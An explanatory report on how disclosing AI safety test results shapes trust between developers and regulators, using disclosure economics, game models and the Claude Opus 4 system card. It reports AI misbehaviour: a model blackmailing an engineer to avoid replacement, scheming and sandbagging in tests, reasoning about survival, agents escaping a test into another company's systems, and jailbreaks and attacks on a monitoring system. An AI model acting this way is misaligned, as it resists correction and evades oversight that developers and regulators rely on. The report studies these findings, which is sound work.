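# How disclosing safety test results affects trust between AI developers and regulators

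## What developers test, who learns the results, and what trust means here

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities and behaviour that could cause grave harm. A safety test result is a finding from such a test, whether the developer's own staff or an outside tester ran it. Disclosure means sharing a result outside the organisation that holds it, publicly or in confidence, and also covers that organisation's accounts of accidents. Few laws specify what developers must disclose, so developers make most of these decisions themselves.

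In this report, "regulator" means any public body that receives test results: agencies with legal powers, legislatures, and government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), even where these cannot compel anyone. All of them depend on developers for much of what they know. Developers know which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, but much of this never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments. Regulators have to trust developers when they base decisions on what developers tell them, and developers have to trust regulators with any damaging results they hand over. Disclosure can strengthen or destroy trust in both directions, partly because test results are hard to interpret.

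### What a test can show

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to use it for harm. CyberSecEval 2, for example, is a set of tasks in attacking software. Some involve buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the space a program has reserved for it and possibly take over the program. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited only 5% of these flaws. Researchers on a project named Naptime then built a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and returns the results to it), and the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude from this case, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that a model's success on a test proves it has the capability, but its failure may only show that the testers didn't find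 a way to bring the capability out.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Testers might leave the password to a restricted system in a file that the model must read for a routine office task, and watch whether it uses the password. Researchers call this trap a honeypot. Its results are also lopsided, because a model that uses the password has shown a bad tendency, while one that doesn't may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. A model might also do badly on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Its example was a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

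So when a developer tells a regulator that it found no dangerous capability, that result depends on how well it searched as well as on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group with a long record of pessimism about AI safety, still accept that a negative result can be worth something in principle. To rule out misuse by people, testers only have to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. They can gain an advantage, for instance by testing a copy of the model that has had no safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to rule out harm from a model that acts autonomously.

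Officials can also misread tests on such copies. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block suspect requests. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get, while a test with them off measures what could be obtained by a thief or by a user with a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block). The same model may look harmless in one test and alarming in the other, and both results are correct. An official who thinks the alarming result describes the product on sale will overreact, and one who has seen only the reassuring result won't know what happens when somebody finds a jailbreak.

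Government testers have tried to settle what a test report should include. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of public testing bodies, asks evaluators to give the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the result, and their own ties to the developer. Uncertainty matters when comparing models. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a competitor's score of 87 doesn't prove that the competitor's model is more capable or more dangerous.

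### Who gains and who loses

Developers have some reasons to disclose safety test results. Outside experts can use what a company reveals about its safeguards to find weaknesses that its own staff missed, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. A reputation for caution also helps attract customers. Anthropic courts businesses by stressing its attention to safety, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But details of safeguards can help attackers, and a test that the safeguards failed embarrasses the company that ran it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* expects developers to be most reluctant to release results that show such failures, which are also the results a regulator would most like to have.

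Anthropic described such costs in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering. Of the 335 pages, 93 covered risks to the business. Injured parties could sue over harm that its models cause, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company's stance on safety could also bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies about to sell shares commonly list a wide range of risks, so one should not make too much of this list. But the filing does show that the law already requires candour towards investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about the risks to everybody else.

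Disclosure helps regulators learn of dangers early. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if officials cannot see into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. It also recommends that governments follow progress abroad so that they notice when rival states come close to dangerous capabilities. But disclosure also exposes regulators to blame, because an official who received a warning and did nothing is in a worse position than one who never received it. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants asked what protects a developer, an evaluator or a government body that discloses a risk before anyone has a remedy. Without legal protection, all three may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

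Rival developers can learn from a disclosure how a competitor builds or protects its models, though *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that publishing what competitors already know does little or no harm. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mint reported, warns that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" against the whole industry. Each company therefore has an interest in its rivals' models being safe, but also some interest in its rivals not disclosing safety problems.

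External evaluators, which are testers outside the developer such as the nonprofit METR, depend on developers for access. They may lose the next invitation if their report is harsh, or their credibility if it is mild. Third parties harmed by an AI system also need information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and at first neither company knew. A victim in that position needs facts within hours, and a careful report a month later is much less useful.

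The public can check almost none of this, and most Americans doubt both the developer that sends a confidential report and the US agency that receives it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. It also found that 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported a May 2026 survey in which two-thirds of respondents thought that federal policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI.

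### Four routes

Developers can publish test results in a public report, usually a system card, which is a document on tests, risks and safeguards that they release with a model. Anyone can read it, compare it with other cards and quote it against the company. Attackers can read it too, so it has to leave out whatever would help them.

A confidential report to a government can carry those details. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators share a safe level of detail with the public, more with governments and other trusted bodies, and full findings, including vulnerabilities, with the developer that has to repair them. Developers' promises to governments are looser. In the version of its safety framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded, Google DeepMind aimed to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability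 level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company kept discretion over what that information would include, and it did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it deployed a model.

An outside test adds a second account to the developer's, but how much it adds depends on what the evaluator could see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators so far have tested models through an external interface, without access to the company's internal systems. The term "independently tested" also fits all four levels of public disclosure that the paper lists as possible for a closer review: nothing, only the fact that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

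Finally, a result may come out through a leak or a press report, and the developer then controls neither the timing nor the wording. The regulator learns both the finding and that the developer had not passed it on, and the second discovery can do more damage than the first. Economists have formal models of what a listener should infer from silence.

### Honesty, competence and intentions

To say that a regulator "trusts" a developer is to run several beliefs together. Organisational research has long separated them. A model by Mayer and colleagues, which *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019) sets out, rests judgements of trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity, and holds that people revise all three in the light of how their trust turns out. For developers and regulators the matching beliefs are somewhat narrower:

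- Trust in honesty is the belief that a party tells what it knows, fully and promptly.
- Trust in competence is the belief that a party can do what it promises, such as contain its own models.
- Trust in intentions is the belief that a party will not use its power or information against one's legitimate interests.

A developer trusts a regulator in this sense if it expects the regulator not to use a candid report against it, even if it doesn't think the regulator wishes it well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that firms sharing sensitive information must trust that neither an aggressive regulator nor any neighbouring agency that obtains the information will use it against them.

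One disclosure can move these beliefs in opposite directions. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company, and found several vulnerabilities previously unknown. An official who read of this would have grounds to think better of Anthropic's honesty, because the company had let a stranger look for faults and the faults became public. The same official would have grounds to think worse of its competence, because the monitoring had holes that its owners had not noticed. (One could answer that inviting the attack was itself competent. That is fair, but it does not make the holes smaller.)

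Trust in a developer's intentions is even more vulnerable, because a hostile reader can attribute a bad motive to any disclosure. Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer. In the partisan opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) used that result as evidence that the company had no business lecturing anyone on responsible AI, and presented its warnings as part of a campaign to rig the rules against competitors. The column is not evidence of Anthropic's motives, but it illustrates how a developer can expect some readers to use a frank report.

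### Reading trust from conduct

Hardly anyone measures trust between developers and regulators directly. Surveys measure the public's trust instead, and their questions tend to be crude. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) notes that researchers commonly measure trust in government with one generic question, although such trust has several sources. Its own three-question index covers only whether people think government is competent to manage AI. Similarly, a respondent who tells Quinnipiac that she has no trust in AI executives may think they are dishonest, incompetent or greedy, and the 74% figure does not separate these reasons.

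The parties' actions are better evidence of trust. A developer that gives a government institute early access to a model, or volunteers bad news, takes a risk it would avoid if it expected abuse. A regulator that accepts a company's account without asking for more is relying on the company's honesty. Formal demands for documents suggest that officials think they have not heard everything, and an investigation suggests it more strongly. An order restricting a model suggests that officials doubt the company's ability to control it, or doubt the company's intentions.

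All of this conduct has other causes too, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War shows. The company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in breach of the First Amendment, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. No safety test result caused the dispute, but it was still going on when the government placed an export order on Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June.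 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded to the order by boasting that his department had thrown the company out three months earlier (Fortune, 2026). The order therefore can't be explained purely as a response to a disclosure.

Friendly conduct can mislead in the same way. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law. A company that gives auditors access because the law requires it has not shown that it trusts anybody. An agency that opens no investigation may be satisfied, or it may lack the staff or legal power to open one. Timing and the reasons officials give help to distinguish these cases, but it helps most to see whether officials treat another developer with a similar result in the same way. That comparison is often unavailable because there are so few frontier developers.

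## How a disclosure changes what the other side believes

A regulator can draw a conclusion from a developer's silence about a model's dangers. In 1981 two economists worked out that silence should count as the worst possible news if everyone reasons well and a few other conditions hold. Nearly every developer would then prefer to disclose. Economists call this result unraveling. AI developers and regulators meet few of its conditions, and each unmet condition gives some developers room to keep quiet.

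### Why silence should count as the worst news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a rational buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying that there were at least three. Likewise, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

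*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result and names a regulated firm facing its regulator as one of the cases it covers. In its model, the informed party holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication takes no effort or expense and the other side can detect that something is missing, the other side's best response to a gap is "extreme skepticism", so the informed party does best to disclose everything.

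To apply this to AI, suppose that every developer tests its model and obtains a danger score, that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that every developer wants its model to look safe. If nobody disclosed, the regulator would put each model at the average, 50. A developer with a score of 30 would gain by publishing it, and so would everyone else below 50. Once they have published, only scores from 50 to 100 are left among the silent, so the regulator's estimate for a silent developer rises to 75. Developers between 50 and 75 now have a reason to publish too. The estimate climbs to 87.5, then to about 94, and it keeps climbing until the only developer with nothing to gain from publishing is one that scored 100. (The rounds are just a way to follow the logic. Developers and regulators who thought it through would go straight to the end.)

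A vague report should not help a developer hide a poor result. If a developer announces only that its model stayed below a critical threshold, a regulator who expects developers to disclose better results when they have them will assume that the model came very close to the threshold.

Grossman asked what a disclosure requirement would add to a law against lying. On his assumptions it adds nothing, because honest sellers volunteer everything anyway. This holds even though he assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again. A developer expects to deal with the same regulator again, which should make concealment even less attractive. So if developers do withhold results, one of his other assumptions must be wrong.

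### Where the argument breaks down for AI

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A regulator often doesn't know which tests a developer has run, so it can't tell whether a developer that discloses nothing is hiding a bad result or has no result to disclose. Dye (1985) analysed this situation, and a small version of his model shows how much this uncertainty matters.

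Let danger be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that a developer holds a test result. A developer without a result has to stay silent, because it cannot prove that it has nothing. A developer with a result publishes it if the danger is below some threshold t, and otherwise hides among those that have none. To find t, one has to work out what silence implies. A silent developer may have no result, which happens with probability 1 − p and goes with an average danger of 1/2. Or it may be hiding one, which happens with probability p(1 − t) and goes with an average danger of (1 + t)/2. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average:

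[(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / (1 − pt)

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution that lies between 0 and 1 is:

t = [1 − √(1 − p)] / p

| Probability that the developer holds a result (p) | Developers hide results above (t) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
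|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 90% |

Even when a regulator is 99% sure that a result exists, it will not see the most dangerous 9% of results, which are the ones it most needs. The danger level above which developers withhold results is also the regulator's estimate for every developer that stays silent. At p = 0.9, this estimate is 0.76, so a developer hiding a danger of 0.95 is rated safer than it is. Developers that have no result are also rated 0.76, although their average danger is 0.5, because the regulator can't distinguish them from those hiding bad results.

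When safety tests can be inconclusive, a developer's silence doesn't necessarily mean the result was bad. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, so buyers can't tell his bad results from inconclusive ones. Tests of AI models are probably more prone to this problem than most, because sandbagging or a weak scaffold can leave a result in doubt.

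In this model, developers have no reason to respond by not testing at all. At p = 0.9, a developer that tests can publish the good results and hide the bad ones, and the regulator will rate its risk at 0.47 on average. If it skips the test, the regulator will rate its risk at 0.76. Any reason to avoid testing has to come from outside the model, such as the fear that a court will punish a company for ignoring a danger it knew about.

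A regulator can make test results harder to hide by learning which tests take place. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Trust AI Regulation?* that organisations assessing AI models should register their experiments in advance. Registration raises p without forcing anyone to publish a result. But as the table shows, p has to get very close to 1 before the worst results are disclosed.

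Disclosure also has to be free, and for AI developers, who have attackers, rivals and lawsuits to worry about, it isn't. Suppose that the regulator knows every developer has a result, but that publishing costs as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous. A developer at 0.8 that publishes ends up, in effect, at 0.9. If everyone above 0.8 stays silent, the regulator puts the silent at 0.9 as well, so developers above that point have no reason to speak. A modest cost is enough to keep the most dangerous fifth of results secret. (The figure of 0.1 is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real cost.)

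Grossman limited his argument to claims that an outsider can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that its model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks is easy to check if someone else can rerun the tasks. The statement that the model has no dangerous hacking ability is much closer to the doctor's claim, because it depends on how hard the developer looked. Grossman proposed warranties against a visible failure, such as a car breaking down, for goods whose quality buyers can't verify, but no AI company could honor a warranty against a catastrophe.

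The assumption that every developer wants to look safe is doubtful too. A high score on a hacking test is bad news for a regulator, but it may be good news for an investor because it suggests the product is capable. When both are paying attention, a developer's silence or frightening announcement could have more than one explanation.

### Bad news and the belief in honesty

Unraveling concerns what a regulator should believe about a model, whereas trust in honesty is a belief about the developer. To update that trust after a disclosure, the regulator has to estimate how likely a candid developer would have been to make the disclosure and how likely an evasive one would have been, then apply Bayes' rule. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

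Suppose that a regulator thinks it 70% likely that a developer is candid. The developer promptly reports that its model failed an important safety test. The regulator believes that a candid developer would make such a report with probability 0.8 and an evasive one with probability 0.3. The probability that the developer is candid becomes

(0.70 × 0.8) / (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86.

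The regulator now thinks worse of the model and better of the company.

Suppose instead that the developer's account of an accident turns out to have understated what happened. The regulator thinks this would happen with probability 0.2 if the developer were candid and 0.8 if it were not. The same calculation puts the probability that the developer is candid at 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. If the developer had made the prompt report beforehand, the understated account would lower the probability from 0.86 to 0.61, which is still below the original 0.70. From 0.37, it would take two prompt reports of bad news to get back above 0.70.

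Trust is easier to lose than to gain here because the understated account is four times as probable from an evasive developer as from a candid one, while prompt bad news is only 2.7 times as probable from a candid developer as from an evasive one. Other circumstances would give other ratios, so trust is not always easier to lose.

When a journalist is about to publish a failed test, even an evasive developer would probably report it first, perhaps with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. A report then raises the regulator's belief that the developer is not evasive only from 0.70 to 0.73. A legally required report is similarly weak evidence if evasive developers also comply, although the regulator still gets the facts. This is also why treatment under self-reporting rules depends on whether the developer came forward before the authority found out.

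The damage from an understated account varies in the same way. In the first days after an accident, even an honest company knows little, and its early figures will often be too low. If the company marks its account as provisional and lists what it hasn't yet examined, the regulator may think there is a 0.6 probability that a candid developer would have had to revise it. The regulator's belief then falls to 0.64 instead of 0.37. But this works only if the regulator accepts that the gaps were honest, which it will not do for a company that has used the word "provisional" to cover evasion before.

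### The same warning, two conclusions

People can also apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same statement and move in opposite directions. For example, two audiences might each think a developer is 50% likely to be candid before it warns that its next model could be dangerous. The first audience thinks warnings put customers off, so it expects them from 80% of candid developers and 30% of others. After the warning, it thinks the developer is 73% likely to be candid. The second audience thinks warnings are good advertising or a way to burden smaller competitors with regulation. It expects them from 50% of candid developers and 80% of others, so its estimate falls to 38%.

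Both audiences reason correctly but disagree about why firms issue warnings, and the warning itself cannot settle that. A second warning of the same kind would move their beliefs to 0.88 and 0.28. So a developer that answers suspicion with more and stronger warnings may increase it, at least among people who already regard warnings as a sales technique. Those people would need evidence that an insincere company would be reluctant to produce, such as a release that it gave up.

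Economists usually study a different kind of disagreement, in which people start from different beliefs but agree on what the evidence means. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when two people disagree in this way, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, closer to his own view. A developer that is sure its model is safe and an official who is sure it isn't can therefore both welcome the same outside test, each expecting it to persuade the other. But this depends on their agreeing what a pass or a failure would mean, which is a good reason to settle that before running the test.

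When a regulator draws on several sources, how much one discloses can affect how much the others do. Kartik and colleagues find that more disclosure by one source encourages the others to disclose more if concealing information is burdensome. If disclosing is burdensome, as it often is for AI developers, the others disclose less. An additional informant or better outside information can then leave the regulator worse off. A government testing institute could in principle have this effect if developers decided that it spared them the expense of reporting.

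### Trust that depends on a record

In all of these examples, the regulator does the judging. But regulators also need a reputation of their own, and several overlapping groups of researchers have used evolutionary game theory to model how regulators might keep one. In these models, agents copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

Alalawi and colleagues model three populations. Users adopt an AI product or refuse it. Creators build the product safely, which costs an extra 0.5, or unsafely, which loses them 1.5 if a regulator enforces the rules. Regulators enforce the rules, at a cost, or do nothing. A regulator earns 4 whenever a user adopts, because its funding depends on adoption.

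If users decide without looking at the regulator's record, regulators eventually stop enforcing the rules. A regulator receives its payoff of 4 whether or not it enforces them, and it saves money by not doing so. Harsher penalties for unsafe creators make no difference, since nobody is left to impose them. Bonuses for catching violators help for a time, but they can start a cycle in which enforcement makes creators comply, regulators then find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe products return.

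Outcomes improve when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its payoff of 4. If all users follow this rule and all creators build safely, a regulator that spends 0.5 on enforcement ends up 3.5 ahead of one that spends nothing. In the simulations, the populations moved towards trust, enforcement and safe products. When enforcement costs 5, however, a regulator that enforces ends up 1 worse off than one that doesn't, so users' caution isn't enough to make enforcement worthwhile. Cautious users also adopted less than trusting ones when even unsafe AI was of some use to them. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for their own capacity to assess large models, where tests are expensive and experts scarce, and cite the UK's spending on its institute as an example.

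This result about incentives depends on the strong assumptions that the regulator's record is public and correct, users are free to refuse the product, and creators cannot move to a more lenient country. The model also largely omits the race between AI companies. More important for disclosure, it concerns users' trust, and no creator in it decides whether to give a regulator a damaging test result. It seems reasonable that developers would also look at a regulator's record before confiding in it, but this is an analogy that the model does not demonstrate.

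Users need a way to learn about the record. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators who can investigate developers or regulators. When commentators reported accurately on developers, users avoided unsafe products, so developers built safe ones even though regulators did nothing. When commentators reported on regulators, the result was the same as before, with enforcement surviving unless it cost too much. But commentators have to find investigating worthwhile. In the main simulations, a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, so even if every user listens, investigating is worthwhile only when the reputation at stake is worth more than twice the cost of investigating. When little reputation was at stake, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

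*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market without a regulator. Users could pay for a media outlet that was usually right (90% of the time in the standard setting), follow a free one that guessed, or ignore the media. Scrutiny often kept products safe, but seldom steadily. Once good reporting had made most products safe, users stopped paying for it and adopted everything. Unsafe creators then became more common until users needed the reporting again. The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one example, this cycle continued when half the creators began by building safely, but when only 45% did, the population ended with only unsafe products and no users. Of nearly 1.2 million starting points, 38.6% ended this way.

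In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, harm falls on the person who adopts the product. But many of the dangers that safety tests look for fall on others, such as the victims of a computer attack, and a customer has little reason to give up a useful AI system for their sake. The case for replacing regulators with media scrutiny is therefore weakest for the most serious dangers. The model also leaves out biased media outlets and users who hear from several outlets at once.

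Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all the roles in the three-party game. Both tended to be less trusting than the theory predicts. Making trust depend on the regulator's record seemed to help with GPT-4o in one-round games, but trust stayed low among the Mistral Large agents. An experiment with two chatbots and a table of payoffs is weak evidence about how institutions behave. But the difference suggests that the good results in the other game models, whose agents copy success, may not hold for players who decide in some other way.

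### Admitting it and being found out

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on a related question, how admitting to using AI in one's work affects trust. Participants trusted people who disclosed their AI use less than people who said nothing about it, but they trusted people even less when somebody else exposed their AI use.

If admitting a problem lowers trust by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 25 (again, illustrative numbers), staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. The larger penalty for exposure therefore favours disclosure only when somebody is reasonably likely to find out.

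Observational evidence also suggests that people respond less favorably to products that disclose AI use, though this evidence is harder to interpret. Since January 2024, the game store Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) collected 508,192 reviews for *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* and compared games that carry this label with games that use older procedural algorithms to assemble levels or worlds. Players recommended the labelled games less often, and many took the use of AI as a sign of low effort by the developer. But the two groups of games differ in genre and price, and perhaps in quality. The comparison also leaves out games that used AI and hid it, so it can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the AI.

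These findings only partly apply to safety tests. An audience may see using AI as taking a shortcut, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous capability has found what the test was designed to detect, and the report can count as evidence of care. Participants in an experiment also judge a stranger once and have no power over that person, while officials deal with the same few companies for years, can ask for the underlying data, and may be able to punish them. Officials also know that powerful models produce alarming results, so an entirely clean report might worry them more than a bad one.

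The loss of trust from self-disclosure is therefore less likely to apply to regulators, and one who values early warnings may even trust a company more for disclosing. The larger loss of trust when someone else exposes the problem is more likely to apply, since a regulator who learns of a failed test from a newspaper also learns that the company kept quiet about it.

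## Published safety reports: the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. One page described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Anthropic chose to report this result, so the case gives some idea of how volunteering bad news affects a company's standing.

### A choice between blackmail and replacement

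Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers the test in three paragraphs. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to accept replacement or resort to blackmail.

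Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. It did so more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer, but less often. Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and the testers had to remove those options to elicit blackmail.

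The 84% is therefore the rate in one scenario built to produce the behaviour. Elsewhere the card describes such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit. That is consistent with a high rate in this scenario, but readers could easily mistake it for a contradiction. The card doesn't give the number of runs or the rates for earlier models, although the AAIMES Network of government testers wants reports to state uncertainty and method, among other things.

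Anthropic launched Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" standard, with stricter security and safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It did this as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not because of the blackmail. It judged that the blackmail and similar behaviour did not pose a major new risk, because it had found no coherent hidden goals and the model was poor at pursuing harmful aims by itself.

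The card also reported that Apollo Research, an external evaluator, had advised against using an early version of Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to an excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely fixed. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from its own tests that the final model behaved much like others already in use, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's assessment that the fix had worked.

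### Headlines and backlash

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) collected headlines about how the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". PC Gamer's headline included the 84% figure and Apollo's finding that the model deceived more than any other it had studied, though Apollo had said this only of the early version. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the Level 3 rating was largely about weapons, but not in its headline.

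Goldman reports that many people on social media attacked Anthropic over another finding in the card, that Opus 4 would sometimes report apparent wrongdoing by its users to the authorities. Some commenters said that such results made users distrust both the model and the company. This is weak evidence of lost trust, since nobody counted the comments or surveyed customers, and angry people are more likely to post.

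Other readers liked the card. Simon Willison, a software developer, called it "so much fun" on his blog. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said the people who needed this information were people like him, who try to keep track of the technology so that it does no great harm. Goldman argued for more disclosure, with more context. The same page impressed some specialists and alarmed part of the public. Two audiences can draw opposite conclusions from one warning if they disagree about why companies issue warnings.

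Goldman names no regulator that acted on the result. By the reasoning in the previous section, such a report should have somewhat improved officials' opinion of Anthropic's honesty, but we have no conduct by officials that would show whether it did.

### Did other companies go quiet?

Anthropic hoped that its openness would put pressure on competitors. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform product, described this to Goldman as a "race to the top". Goldman feared that other companies would instead see the backlash and say less about their own models.

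Two of the lapses she mentions came before the Opus 4 card, so they can't be evidence for this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which it calls a model card. The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and to the G7 countries in 2024. Google's spokesperson did not say whether the UK's government testers had examined the model, though Google had given them earlier Gemini models. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". OpenAI also drew criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 in April without a card, which it justified by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

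These critics objected to the delay and the thin content. They had no bad test result to cite, but the missing card led Fortune to ask whether outside testing had taken place at all. An audience that thinks results probably exist should react to silence in roughly this way. But the criticism came mostly from people who follow AI governance, while Anthropic's candour made headlines in general news and gaming outlets. A company that cared only about its public image could reasonably have concluded that a late, dull report was safer.

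The largest American developers kept publishing, however. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), released that August with Claude Opus 4.1, again contained tests of whether the model would act against its operators. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a programming model, in February 2026. The second card included results that could have made headlines as easily as the blackmail. Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on tests of its knowledge, and that in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. People hired to attack one of the model's safeguards found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeated the safeguard on all the sample requests they had to try.

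This counts against the simplest version of Goldman's fear, but companies may still be running fewer embarrassing tests than before, or leaving more of them out of their reports. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) observe that the public can't know what it isn't told. Anyone who measures candour by counting reports has the same problem. Continued publication also isn't purely a sign of goodwill, since by early 2026 a California law, SB 53, required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them.

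### Results with and without safeguards

A long and frank report can still leave officials unable to judge whether a model is safe. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, blame this partly on companies that test a model only before they apply safeguards, or only after. Officials need both results, because tests without safeguards show what the model could do if it were stolen or jailbroken, and tests with safeguards show how it behaves in ordinary use.

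Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI showed how much one kind of test result can leave out. They estimated four models' abilities from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which probe knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, closer to what an attacker might type, and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

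| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

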